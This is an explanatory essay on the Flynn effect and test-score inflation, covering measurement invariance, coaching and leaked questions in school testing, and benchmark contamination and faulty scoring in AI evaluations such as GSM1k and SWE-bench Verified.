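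### When does a higher score mean more ability?

A later generation's higher scores show greater ability only if the test measures ability in the same way in both generations, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. If it holds, two people of equal ability can expect the same score whichever generation they belong to.

Researchers check it with a model of each subtest:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

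The loading is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds. The intercept is the score expected from someone whose ability is 0, which here is the earlier generation's average. In this invented example, the loadings are the same in both generations.

| Subtest | Loading | Earlier average | Later average | Rise in ability that would explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2 | 10 | 11 | 0.5 |
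| Arithmetic | 3 | 10 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Matrices | 3 | 10 | 14.5 | 1.5 |

A rise of half a unit in ability explains the gains in vocabulary and arithmetic, but it would lift the matrices average only to 11.5. The other 3 points must have a different cause, which the model represents as a rise in the matrices intercept from 10 to 13. For example, a person of average ability in 1950 would score 10, while an equally able person born later would score 13.

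In the model, matrices is the exception because the gains on the other two subtests agree. But the same figures would result if ability had risen by 1.5 units while vocabulary and arithmetic had become harder. The statistics show that the three gains are inconsistent with a single rise in ability, but other evidence is needed to decide which gains to trust.

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps. They first check that the same subtests belong together in both generations, then require equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and finally equal amounts of unexplained variation. If adding a requirement makes the model fit the data much worse, they reject that requirement.

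Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five sets of data in this way in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* Three were Dutch, with results from Wechsler's adult scale in 1967 and 1999, a set of aptitude tests in 1984 and 1995, and a children's intelligence test in 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier papers on rising scores by Must and colleagues and by Teasdale and Owen. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that measurement invariance between generations was "untenable". Some but not all subtests had what they call uniform bias, meaning that people in one generation scored higher than equally able people in the other, by the same amount at every level of ability. The matrices row of the table is an example.

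The whole rise in these scores therefore can't be treated as a rise in the abilities the tests were meant to measure, though part of it may be real, like the half unit in the example. The result doesn't affect comparisons within a generation, because everyone in it benefits from the same higher intercept. It identifies which subtests gained too much or too little, but doesn't explain why.

### Which matrix questions became easier?

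Researchers had to look at individual questions to find a cause. Fox and Mitchum used Flynn's later view to predict which of Raven's questions later generations would find easier.

To complete one of Raven's patterns, the test-taker has to find the rules that connect its figures. In an easy question, the parts that correspond look alike. For example, the number of identical dots might grow from left to right. In a hard question, the parts that correspond may look different and sit in different places, so that they share nothing but their role in the pattern. This puzzle, adapted from one by Fox and Mitchum, works in the same way:

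KLM is to MKL as TKT is to LL_

The answer is K, because every letter in each half then appears exactly twice. The solver can't tell from the letter K itself that it is half of a pair, so they have to think of "pair" as a possible role and then test it. The rule itself is familiar, since people also match pairs when they sort socks.

Fox and Mitchum graded every rule in the 36 questions of the Advanced Progressive Matrices by how dissimilar its corresponding parts were. If people had become better at abstraction, they should have gained most on the questions with the most dissimilar parts. More rules should make a question harder for everyone, but the number of rules should not predict the gain.

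One study compared published results from two groups tested at about age 20: 2,256 Britons born around 1940 and 1,611 students born around 1990 in four countries. The groups had almost the same overall success rate, 60 and 63 per cent, so the comparison shows which questions each group found easy rather than how much scores had risen. As predicted, the later group's advantage tended to be greater on questions with more dissimilar parts (a correlation of 0.60). Its correlation with the number of rules in a question was −0.10, which is compatible with zero. If later generations could simply hold more in mind at once, they should have gained most on the questions with many rules.

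The two groups differed in sex and background as well as year of birth. The earlier group was mostly male and included 1,500 air force recruits and 500 applicants for telephone engineering. The later group was mostly female and consisted of undergraduates, about four-fifths of them recruited through psychology departments and the rest engineering students. Fox and Mitchum assembled the later group from five studies, and found the same pattern when they compared each study separately with the earlier group. The result therefore can't be due to one unusual sample among the five, but it could be due to something unusual about the earlier group, which was British.

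They also analysed individuals' answers and found that earlier-born people had worked out more of the rules than later-born people with the same raw score. Equal raw scores therefore did not mean equal performance. This is a failure of measurement invariance, and the difference in rules worked out offers a psychological explanation for it. But the earlier-born people in this comparison were also older, and reasoning declines with age.

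Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, removed that problem by comparing two groups of the same age, born 20 years apart. They also used different tests, with 30 questions about series of letters and 30 about series of months and days. In the series *aybycydy*, the next letter is *e*. The unchanging *y* marks the pattern, and the other letters follow the alphabet. The series *abbacddceff* also continues with *e*, but the solver has to see that the letters come in groups of four, and that each group repeats its second letter and ends with its first. Among people with the same overall ability, those born later again did better on the more abstract questions.

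The same prediction held for shapes, letters and words, which is impressive because a trick that worked only on Raven's matrices would not have carried over to the other two tests. All three tests measure the discovery of rules, however, so the results provide little evidence about whether people also became better at, for example, judging an argument or planning a business. The more abstract series may also demand more working memory, but Fox and Mitchum reject this as an explanation of the difference between generations.

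They also object to relying on statistics alone to decide which gains are real. Factor models define an ability by the differences between people within a generation, so they can't detect an ability that nearly everyone has mastered, because it produces almost no differences. Suppose half the people of 1910 looked for hidden rules and nearly everyone does today. Looking for hidden rules would hardly count as an ability in today's data, and the improvement since 1910 would appear as a shifted intercept. A statistician would then label the improvement "bias", although many people would say that people had learned to think.

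### Questions that changed with the times

Item drift can make scores rise or fall without any change in how people think. For example, a general-knowledge question about a singer is easy while the singer is famous but hard thirty years later.

A study published in 2015 reported that French scores on Wechsler's adult scale had declined between 1999 and 2009. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021) re-examined the evidence in *No negative Flynn effect in France*. Scores had fallen on five subtests and stayed constant on the others. About a quarter of the questions in those five had become significantly harder for people of the same ability. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had declined, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence that the French had become less intelligent.

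A modest drift in the difficulty of some questions can noticeably shift the average score. Suppose a test has 40 questions and a standard deviation of 5 correct answers, and the share of people who answer correctly falls by 10 percentage points on ten of the questions. The average then falls by one correct answer, or 3 IQ points, which equals the usual Flynn effect over a decade.

Drift also affects Flynn's method of giving the same people an old and a new test. If some of the old test's questions have become obsolete, people score lower on it than their ability warrants, which shrinks the gap between the two tests and therefore the estimated gain. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* (2022) studied this problem using the questions shared by the 1989, 1999 and 2009 French editions of Wechsler's adult scale. These anchor items let researchers compare how people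 of equal ability did on the same question in different decades. As the title indicates, drift in the questions distorted the estimated gains.

Even within one school subject, results on different questions can move in opposite directions. *Putting the Flynn effect under the microscope* tracked American children's answers to individual questions on a mathematics test from 1986 to 2004. The proportion of correct answers rose by 10 percentage points or more on some questions but stayed the same or fell on others. An average over the whole test would have hidden these differences, and a test with a different selection of the same kinds of questions could have shown a different trend.

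Drift is therefore a serious problem for small changes and for tests of knowledge. It is a less convincing explanation of the gains on Raven's matrices, whose shapes don't become dated. If those questions became easier for people of equal ability, the most likely reason is that people had learned a better way to approach them, which is the explanation Fox and Mitchum tested.

### Did general intelligence rise?

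People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists account for these correlations with a general factor, *g*. A subtest's *g* loading measures how strongly it correlates with *g*. Researchers who think *g* is the core of intelligence consider the gains real only if they are gains in *g*.

Arthur Jensen's method of correlated vectors calculates the correlation between subtests' *g* loadings and their score gains. Influences on IQ that are at least partly biological, such as inbreeding, usually have their largest effects on the subtests with the highest *g* loadings. Generational gains don't follow this pattern, which Armstrong and Woodley (2013) take as evidence that the Flynn effect is not a rise in *g*. In a meta-analysis that supported this view, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013) found a modest negative correlation between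 *g* loadings and gains.

*g* can rise even when the gains on subtests correlate negatively with their *g* loadings. In this invented example, *g* rises by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, which raises each subtest score in proportion to its loading. Scores on two of the subtests also rise for reasons unrelated to *g*.

| Subtest | *g* loading | Gain from *g* | Separate gain | Total gain |
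|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Block design | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Coding | 0.4 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The subtest with the highest loading has the smallest total gain, so loadings and gains have a strong negative correlation even though *g* has risen substantially. The same totals could also arise without any rise in *g*, if the three subtests had improved separately by 6, 7.5 and 10.5 points. The method can rule out that *g* explains all of the gains, but not that it explains some of them.

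A single study also gives an imprecise estimate. With eleven subtests, an observed correlation of −0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.3. Pooling many studies reduces this uncertainty but not the ambiguity in the table.

In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used more detailed data, the scores of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky. Researchers had tested the twins at up to five ages between 7 and 15, from 1957 to 1999, using three editions of Wechsler's scale for children. The data showed two signs of the Flynn effect. Children born later scored about 3 points a decade higher on the same edition, and scores dropped whenever the researchers switched to an edition with newer norms.

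Giangrande and colleagues first fitted a model in which every subtest could rise only in proportion to its *g* loading. In this model, *g* rose by 3.1 points a decade. They then allowed one subtest at a time to depart from that proportion, and eight of the eleven departed significantly. Coding, in which children copy symbols according to a key, gained about 3.25 points a decade more than the rise in *g* predicted, and vocabulary gained 3.25 fewer. Only comprehension, arithmetic and a puzzle-assembly subtest showed no significant departure.

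Most of the other departures were smaller, so the general rise is a fair first approximation for these children. But the estimate of that rise depends on the model. Each time Giangrande and colleagues freed one subtest, they assumed that the other ten had gained in proportion to *g*, yet most of those ten failed the same check when it was applied to them. The model also fitted poorly on two standard measures, with values of about 0.62 where researchers usually want 0.95, partly because it allowed for only one general factor.

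The study also weakens the second premise of Flynn's original argument. Children gained more on the non-verbal half of the test than on the verbal half at most ages when gains were measured by the drop in scores at each new edition. But when gains were measured by year of birth, children gained 3.1 points a decade on the verbal half and 2.9 on the non-verbal half, a difference well within the margin of error. How much larger the gains are on tests with little taught content can therefore depend on how researchers measure them.

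### Falling scores in Germany, rising scores in Austria

A later fall in test scores would be worrying if people had simply become more intelligent during the twentieth century. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found such a fall on the kind of test that had shown the largest gains. Representative samples totalling 19,474 German 15-year-olds took a reasoning test alongside PISA, the international survey of school achievement. They had 14 minutes to work out the missing shapes in 16 sequences. Average performance fell by about a third of a standard deviation between 2012 and 2022, equivalent to 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade.

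Unlike the French decline, this one passed a strict test of measurement invariance. The questions kept their relative difficulty, so the result can't be explained by a few of them becoming harder or easier, and Oberleiter and colleagues interpret it as a real change in ability. They suggest that teenagers with smartphones may spend less time on activities like reading maps and solving puzzles.

But tests of invariance only detect questions that become harder or easier relative to the others. If every question becomes harder by about the same amount, the result looks like a fall in ability. A change in the test's format could have this effect, and so could a general loss of effort on a test that doesn't count towards students' marks. The German students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022. After the adjustment for measurement, the average fell by 3.8 points between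 2012 and 2018, when the format changed, and by only 1.4 points between 2018 and 2022, when it stayed the same. The smaller fall is therefore better evidence of a decline in reasoning, although it spans the pandemic.

Austrian results suggest the opposite. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, compared samples from 2005, 2011 and 2018, with 1,392 people aged 14 to 85. From 2005 to 2018, scores rose by 3 to 14 IQ points on all six parts of the test. The largest gain was on number series, which, like matrices, require people to find a rule. The 2005 sample was not representative of the population, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

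Andrzejewski and colleagues also looked for a weakening of *g*. Their idea is that people increasingly specialize, so skill at one kind of task becomes a weaker predictor of skill at another. A single factor could explain 90.8 per cent of the variation in scores in 2005, 90.1 per cent in 2011 and 89.2 per cent in 2018. The fall is consistent but small, and the margins of error overlap so much that it was not statistically significant. The words "Decreasing *g*" in the paper's title overstate this evidence.

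The correlations among subtests, like the correlation between an old and a new test, do not depend on the average score. Even if the correlations among subtests had clearly weakened, that would not mean people had less general ability.

Specialization could explain why gains differ from one ability to another, but it doesn't easily explain the German result. Oberleiter and colleagues point out that specialization should raise scores in each area, not lower them. They also cite declines in the same kind of reasoning in Norway, the United States and Austria, so there is evidence of both gains and declines in Austria. Differences between tests and samples may matter as much as differences between countries, and there is not yet good evidence that intelligence is falling generally.

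### What each side can still maintain

Researchers who call the gains "hollow" mean that people have become better at certain subtests without becoming more intelligent. They have strong evidence that the gains are uneven, do not follow *g* loadings and often violate measurement invariance. But to conclude that people are no more intelligent, they must also assume that intelligence is the same thing as *g*.

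Giangrande and colleagues reject that assumption. They regard *g* as a useful statistical summary and point out that other theories explain the correlations among subtests without a single underlying ability. They also borrow Flynn's argument that gains can matter even if they don't follow *g* loadings exactly. Iodine deficiency and brain injury lower test scores in patterns that don't follow those loadings exactly either, and nobody dismisses the losses as hollow.

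This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the gains are trivial, but it doesn't show that an IQ point measures the same quantity in every generation. A defender of real gains can argue that many people became better at finding abstract rules, and that the improvement appears on tests with different content. But the evidence doesn't show that the average person in 1909 was as limited as someone who scores 71 today.

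Flynn's 1987 position holds up best as a warning about comparing generations. His stronger claim, that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence, relied on a shortage of achievements that he could not measure well. Studies of individual test questions offer a more specific explanation of the gains, but it has not been tested directly outside the examination room. Nobody gave people in 1910 practical problems and kept the results, so researchers can't check whether their descendants would do better on those too.

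The dispute makes little difference to an examiner using old norms. Today's children will get IQs that are too high, whether their extra correct answers come from greater intelligence, a habit of abstract thinking or questions that have become easier.

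## How can real gains be told from coaching and leaked questions?

Most children who take an IQ test have never seen the questions, and their teachers have no reason to drill them for it. But by the 1980s, many American states and districts were judging schools by their pupils' scores on achievement tests, and were giving the same test year after year. Scores could rise because pupils knew more, or only because their teachers had become familiar with the test.

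### Every state above average

Third graders in West Virginia averaged the 65th percentile on a national achievement test, well above the 50th percentile, the middle of the reference sample. John Cannell, a physician in the state, doubted this because West Virginia had the third-lowest college entrance scores in the country. *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) surveyed all 50 states and reported that none was below the publishers' norm at the elementary level. Of the 3,503 school districts with results, 2,857 (82 per cent) were above it. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

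States in the survey reported their results in different statistics, and some scored below the norm in one subject. Hawaii's third graders, for example, were at the 42nd percentile in reading and the 75th in mathematics. Cannell's table also lists 77 per cent of them as "average and above average" in reading, but those score bands contain 77 per cent of any reference sample by definition. These flaws affect the results for a few states more than the overall pattern, which later researchers accepted.

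Test publishers, much like Flynn, said that pupils had improved and the norms were out of date. Most of the publishers and officials who spoke to Education Week (1987) denied that the scores were inflated. A study by the publisher CTB compared pupils who took its test in 1987 with its national sample from 1981 and found average gains of 8 points or more in each grade (Education Week, 1988). But pupils would also have scored higher if teachers had been preparing them for CTB's test.

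Cannell also argued that the norms were too easy from the start, because the reference samples had no special preparation and included more children in special education than schools later tested. Pupils in Arkansas and Oklahoma scored around the 60th percentile in the first year of a new test, when its norms could hardly have been out of date. He also blamed schools for reusing the same questions and working them into their lessons. Every state that reused a commercial test reported improvement that year, but three states that varied the questions or the schools they tested did not.

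Scores often dropped when a district changed tests. In 1986, Washington, D.C., replaced a 17-year-old test with a 5-year-old one, and its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. Cannell saw such drops as a sign of coaching, but the new test's norms were also about twelve years newer. Scores would fall under either Cannell's explanation or the publishers', so the size of the drop doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

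To tell real gains from the effects of coaching and leaked questions, Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990), in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that gives secure questions to a sample of pupils and has few consequences for schools. If pupils had really improved, their NAEP results should have risen too. Shepard writes in *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?* that the scores states and districts reported were rising faster than NAEP results could corroborate.

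Linn and colleagues partly accepted the publishers' explanation. In a summary that American Educator (1999) quotes, Linn lists old norms among the causes, along with repeated use of the same questions, narrow teaching, and the exclusion of more pupils from school testing than from the reference samples. Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability*, adds that when a state's test and NAEP show different trends, NAEP is not necessarily right, because the state may have improved at something that NAEP does not test.

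The discrepancy between state tests and NAEP has lasted. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared trends from 2009 to 2024 and found that state tests overstated NAEP's two-year trends by 0.05 standard deviations on average, or 0.75 points on an IQ scale. Over a decade that would add up to nearly 4 points, more than the usual Flynn effect, but states change their tests too often for the error to build up without interruption. The two kinds of test still give largely the same picture of where pupils improved most, with an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between their trends.

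### An unfamiliar test of the same material

NAEP could show that something was wrong nationally, but it tested different pupils on somewhat different material. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave the same pupils a second test. The pupils were third graders in a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. The district had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another after 1986, and its schools were under pressure to do well on the current one.

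In the spring of 1990, some pupils also took the test that the district had dropped four years earlier. Others answered new questions in the same style as the current test, from the same publisher. A third group took a test that Koretz and colleagues had written to cover the same content with other kinds of question, such as open-ended ones. The researchers had already tried this test in two other districts, so they could adjust for its greater difficulty.

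| Second test | How it differed from the current test | Drop in mathematics (percentile points) | Drop in reading (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | New questions, same style | 0 | 2 |
| Former test | Another commercial multiple-choice test | 16 | 4 |
| Researchers' test | Same content, other kinds of question | 15 | 7 |

The 16-point drop comes from about 750 pupils, whose median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on the current test and the 51st on the former one. Koretz and colleagues had converted the former test to newer norms, so old norms can't explain the difference. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation, because pupils did as well on the parallel form as on the current test, even though the parallel form, like the former test, didn't count for anything.

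The results also give a rough estimate of how much of the district's improvement was real. The median school's mathematics score on the current test was 3.7 in 1987, when the test was new, and 4.3 in 1990. These are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the score of an average third grader in spring and each 0.1 is about a month of school. In 1990 the median school scored 3.7 on the former test, which by then was unfamiliar. Schools therefore did no better on an unfamiliar test in 1990 than in 1987, and little or none of the six-month gain seems to have carried over to a different test. The estimate is rough because the two tests use different scales.

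The difference was much larger at some schools than on average. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the former test, and one scored more than three years lower. Reading is less clear because the median school's score fell by eight months when the district changed tests and recovered by only one month in the next three years, so there was little gain to be inflated.

### Leaked questions and practice are different faults

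The parallel form helps to explain the inflated scores in this district. If teachers had mainly been drilling the actual questions, scores should have fallen on any new ones, but they fell only when pupils took a different test. Shepard, one of Koretz's co-authors, concluded that most inflation came from extensive practice with the same kinds of question in the same format. In a survey she cites, 68 per cent of teachers in high-pressure districts said they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the year.

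In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps argues that the main problem was lax test security, not pressure on schools. That may be true elsewhere, but in this district the results on the parallel form count against it. However, pupils took the parallel form a few weeks after the real test, and the extra practice could have hidden a small effect of leaked questions.

This hypothetical example shows how coaching and leaked questions affect different tests. A person can solve 60 per cent of the problems of a certain kind, and the three tests are equally hard.

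| What happened before the test | Original test | New questions, same style | Different kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One question in five leaked | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| Practice that helps only with this style | 68% | 68% | 60% |

In the second row, the test-taker remembers the answers to the fifth of the questions that leaked and solves 60 per cent of the rest. The score falls on new questions because there are no answers to remember. In the third row, practice helps just as much on new questions in the same style as on the old ones, so the two scores agree but both are misleading, and the problem shows up only on a different kind of test.

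Practising for a test can produce real learning. A pupil who practises fractions on test-like worksheets and can then use fractions in a recipe has learned fractions. In the 1980s, supporters of high-stakes testing used this reasoning to argue that a good test gives teachers a clear target. Shepard replied with experiments in which pupils coached on one type of question often couldn't show the same skill in a slightly different format. Whether practice has inflated a score therefore depends on what the score is used to claim. The district's scores were an accurate guide to how pupils would do on that publisher's mathematics tests, but parents and officials wanted to know how well pupils could do mathematics in general.

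### New questions for AI models

The AI equivalent of a leaked exam is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where most benchmarks and many discussions of their answers are freely available. A model trained on a question is more likely to answer it correctly than an equally able model that wasn't, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

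Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used a parallel form to test whether leaked questions had raised scores on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school math word problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems' text tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had partly memorized it. The strongest models of the time dropped little or not at all.

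School arithmetic no longer challenges leading models, so GSM1k now matters mainly as an example of method. Its reassuring result for the strongest models is like the top row of Koretz's table. The result is good evidence that those models had not simply memorized GSM8K, but it doesn't show that they would do as well on other kinds of problems. Later researchers made smaller changes to existing problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem could shift scores drastically.

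Evaluators can also use questions written after the developer collected the training data. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, gave models problems from mathematics competitions soon after each competition took place. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on a well-known 2024 competition, but the best models also did well on difficult new problems from 2025. As with GSM1k, contamination had raised some scores but did not explain the strongest models' ability.

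Testing a model on questions published after its training data was collected protects only against leaks of those exact questions. Competition problems often resemble earlier ones, and a developer can train a model on thousands of those. The protection is also temporary, because the next model's training data may include this year's questions.

New tests are also often small. If a competition has 30 problems and a model can solve 80 per cent of such problems, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points from chance alone. The difference between two years' scores then has a standard error of about 10 points, so comparing them can't reliably detect a leak that adds 5 points. If each set has 1,200 problems and the model solves 90 per cent, the standard error of the difference is a little over 1 point.

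School testers have the same trouble with NAEP, whose samples are small. Reardon and colleagues estimate that the reliability of its two-year trends for individual states is only 0.45, which means that less than half of the variation in those trends reflects real differences. In some cases, the trend on a state's own test, adjusted for bias and imprecision, is a better estimate of the true NAEP trend than the observed NAEP trend is. AI evaluators could similarly use a small set of new questions to estimate how inflated an old benchmark is across many models, and then correct the large set of old scores instead of discarding it.

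Testers who compare a model's scores on old and new questions also need to know that the two sets are equally hard. Koretz and colleagues could compare the difficulty of their tests in school districts that did not teach to the current one. There may be no similar group of current models, since nearly all of them are trained on text from the public internet. Older models that have been preserved are a partial substitute. If a model's training ended before either set of questions existed, it can't have seen them, so any reliable difference between its scores must come from the questions. This works only if the older model can solve a reasonable share of both sets.

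### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A leak is harder to measure when the benchmark also has faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, measures how well models fix real problems in existing software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public programming projects, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. Developers reported scores on it when they released their models, and OpenAI tracks progress on such tasks as part of its framework for preventing severe harm.

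In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI found serious faults in the benchmark itself, so the slow rise did not necessarily mean that the remaining tasks were too hard for the models.

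An audit of SWE-bench Verified examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or about 82, had automatic tests that rejected working solutions. These were about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A programmer who solved every task correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84 per cent, so the best models were already close to the highest score anyone could honestly expect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labelled "Flawed".

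OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions during training, which it compared to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The projects are public, including the original programmers' fixes. A model that remembers the original fix can pass even a faulty test, because the test accepts that fix. Above about 84 per cent, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

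Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked solutions raise it, so a score of 80 per cent could come from a very good model that lost marks to faulty tests, or from a weaker one that had memorised some of the answers. New tasks of the same kind would reveal the leak, but they could also reject correct solutions if their automatic tests were written in the same way. OpenAI found the faults only by examining individual tasks.

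### Does a benchmark measure the ability it is named after?

Even a benchmark with no leaks or faulty tests may lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the ability or trait people take it to measure. The district's mathematics scores had this problem too, because they accurately showed how students did on one test but were a poor measure of how well they knew mathematics.

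For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many of the benchmarks had weaknesses in how they defined an ability, chose tasks to represent it or scored answers. A puzzle that requires an elaborate answer format, for example, also tests whether the model can follow formatting rules. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so in most cases readers couldn't tell whether a small difference in scores was due to chance.

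The review relied on experts' judgment, whereas Kearns tried to assess validity statistically. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 publicly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning problems, and first applied the kind of statistical model that psychologists use to find *g*. A single factor explained 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was related to the language models' size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so Kearns suspected that this apparent general ability mostly reflected size.

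Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which adds size as an influence on each capability and replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing at the bottom and a ceiling at the top. No single factor dominated in this model. The three largest explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation and corresponded loosely to simple tasks, tasks that need common sense, and tasks with many steps.

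Kearns concludes that including size showed that the general factor was an illusion. But a version of the model with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, with factors of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so most of the change must come from the curve. The straight-line model may have produced a large general factor partly because it mishandled scores near the floor and ceiling. The same error could affect analyses of saturated benchmarks.

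A valid measure of ability should also predict results on tasks it has not used. Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted the prediction to the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method and 1.47 for an existing one. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounted for about 70 per cent of it. The leaderboard's 4,395 models also share only 64 basic designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

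Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will cancel out their individual errors. That works for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as those caused by an awkward answer format, but it works badly for contamination, because a developer that trains on internet text may expose a model to dozens of benchmarks at once. Scores would then rise together, and a statistical model would treat the shared rise as ability. Koretz and colleagues would have had the same problem if they had combined several tests that the district was already preparing its pupils for. They needed a test that nobody had prepared for, and so do AI evaluators. Hong provided a small example by giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

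### Inflated scores in a danger test

A leaked question usually does less harm in a dangerous-capability test than in a school test, because evaluators use low scores to rule out a capability and leaks generally raise scores. If a model does badly even after seeing some of the answers, the case for ruling out the capability is stronger than if it had seen none. If leaks lift a harmless model above the threshold, the developer takes unnecessary precautions, which is expensive but safer than missing a real danger.

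A memorized answer can itself be dangerous. If a test asks for a missing step in making a pathogen and the model remembers the answer from its training data, it can also give that step to a user. Its score then overstates its scientific reasoning but not its knowledge of that step. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of hacking exercises may be overrated as a general programmer and still be very good at breaking into systems that resemble the exercises.

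Leaks do more damage to trends. Suppose three successive models can really solve 30, 40 and 50 per cent of a test's problems, but leaks add 10 points to the second score and 20 to the third. The published scores are then 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Anyone who extends that trend will expect the next model to score 90 per cent, when the trend in real ability points to 60. If the developer then switches to new questions, the score will fall to about 60 per cent and look like a setback, much as scores fell in Washington when the district changed tests.

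A known leak also gives people a reason to dismiss an alarming result. A developer may say that its model only remembered the answers, and the score alone can't show whether that is true. If the model scores about as well on new questions of the same kind, memorized answers are not the explanation, and the developer has to take the result seriously. Keeping the new questions private preserves this check, whether or not it also slows saturation.

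Faulty scoring is more dangerous than a leak because it can make a capable model look safe. If a cyberattack test had the same share of faulty tasks as SWE-bench Verified, a model that could carry out every attack might score only 84 per cent. A developer that had set its danger threshold at 90 per cent would conclude that the model lacked the capability.

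## What happened when out-of-date norms decided who fell below a cut-off?

An IQ score that is 5 points too high makes no practical difference to most people, but it matters a great deal when a rule attaches consequences to a particular score. The best-known cut-off is an IQ of about 70, below which psychologists may diagnose intellectual disability, formerly called mental retardation. This cut-off has helped American schools decide which children get special education and, since 2002, has helped courts decide which murderers a state may execute.

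### How a line at 70 moved

A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, so about 2.3 per cent of the reference sample fall below it. Flynn (2009) writes in *The WAIS-III and WAIS-IV* that psychologists trusted this cut-off because they believed that roughly the same share of people had an intellectual disability. But the cut-off is still based on how the original sample performed. If scores rise by 0.3 points a year, fewer people fall below it every year.

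| Age of the norms | Average IQ of today's population on them | Share scoring below 70 | Number per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 1 in 44 | 22,800 |
| 10 years | 103 | 1 in 72 | 13,900 |
| 20 years | 106 | 1 in 122 | 8,200 |
| 25 years | 107.5 | 1 in 161 | 6,200 |

The norms of the original WISC dated from 1947–48, and Flynn puts the gain in scores by 1972 at 7.63 points. By then, only about 1 child in 165 would have scored below 70 on the old norms. The WISC-R's new norms returned the figure to 1 in 44, so nearly four times as many children now fell below the cut-off, although the children were no different. Flynn had raised the problem by 1985, in a paper whose title includes the question "Do we really have a criterion of mental retardation?"

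These calculations estimate how many children would score below 70 if every child took the test. Fewer or more children might be diagnosed, because schools test only the children someone has referred, and a diagnosis also requires difficulty with everyday life. The calculations also assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the least able children's scores rose as much as other children's.

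Between 1989 and 2002, American schoolchildren gained more than 4 points on the WISC, enough to halve the share scoring below 70 on unchanged norms. They gained nothing on the Vineland scales, which measure how well people cope with everyday life. Flynn uses this result to answer the argument that fewer children fell below the cut-off because children had become more able and fewer were disabled. The Vineland result is an average for all schoolchildren, so it is little direct evidence about the least able, but it gives no sign that disability had become half as common.

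### What happened in schools

American law requires schools to re-test children in special education at least every three years, so many children took one edition of the WISC and then the next. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003) used the records of nearly 9,000 children in nine school systems from when schools were replacing the WISC-R with the WISC-III. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance*, which draws on the same kind of records, summarizes their findings.

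Low-scoring children who moved to the WISC-III lost about 5 points, which is what 17 years of gains at 0.3 points a year would produce. Many of them had previously scored between 70 and 75, so the loss took them below the cut-off, and diagnoses of intellectual disability rose significantly. Children who took the WISC-R both times gained less than a point on average, and their diagnoses did not rise significantly, so it is unlikely that the children who switched tests were simply falling further behind as they got older. A loss of about 5 points is also plausible because Giangrande and colleagues found that new editions lowered the Louisville twins' scores by roughly 3 to 7 points.

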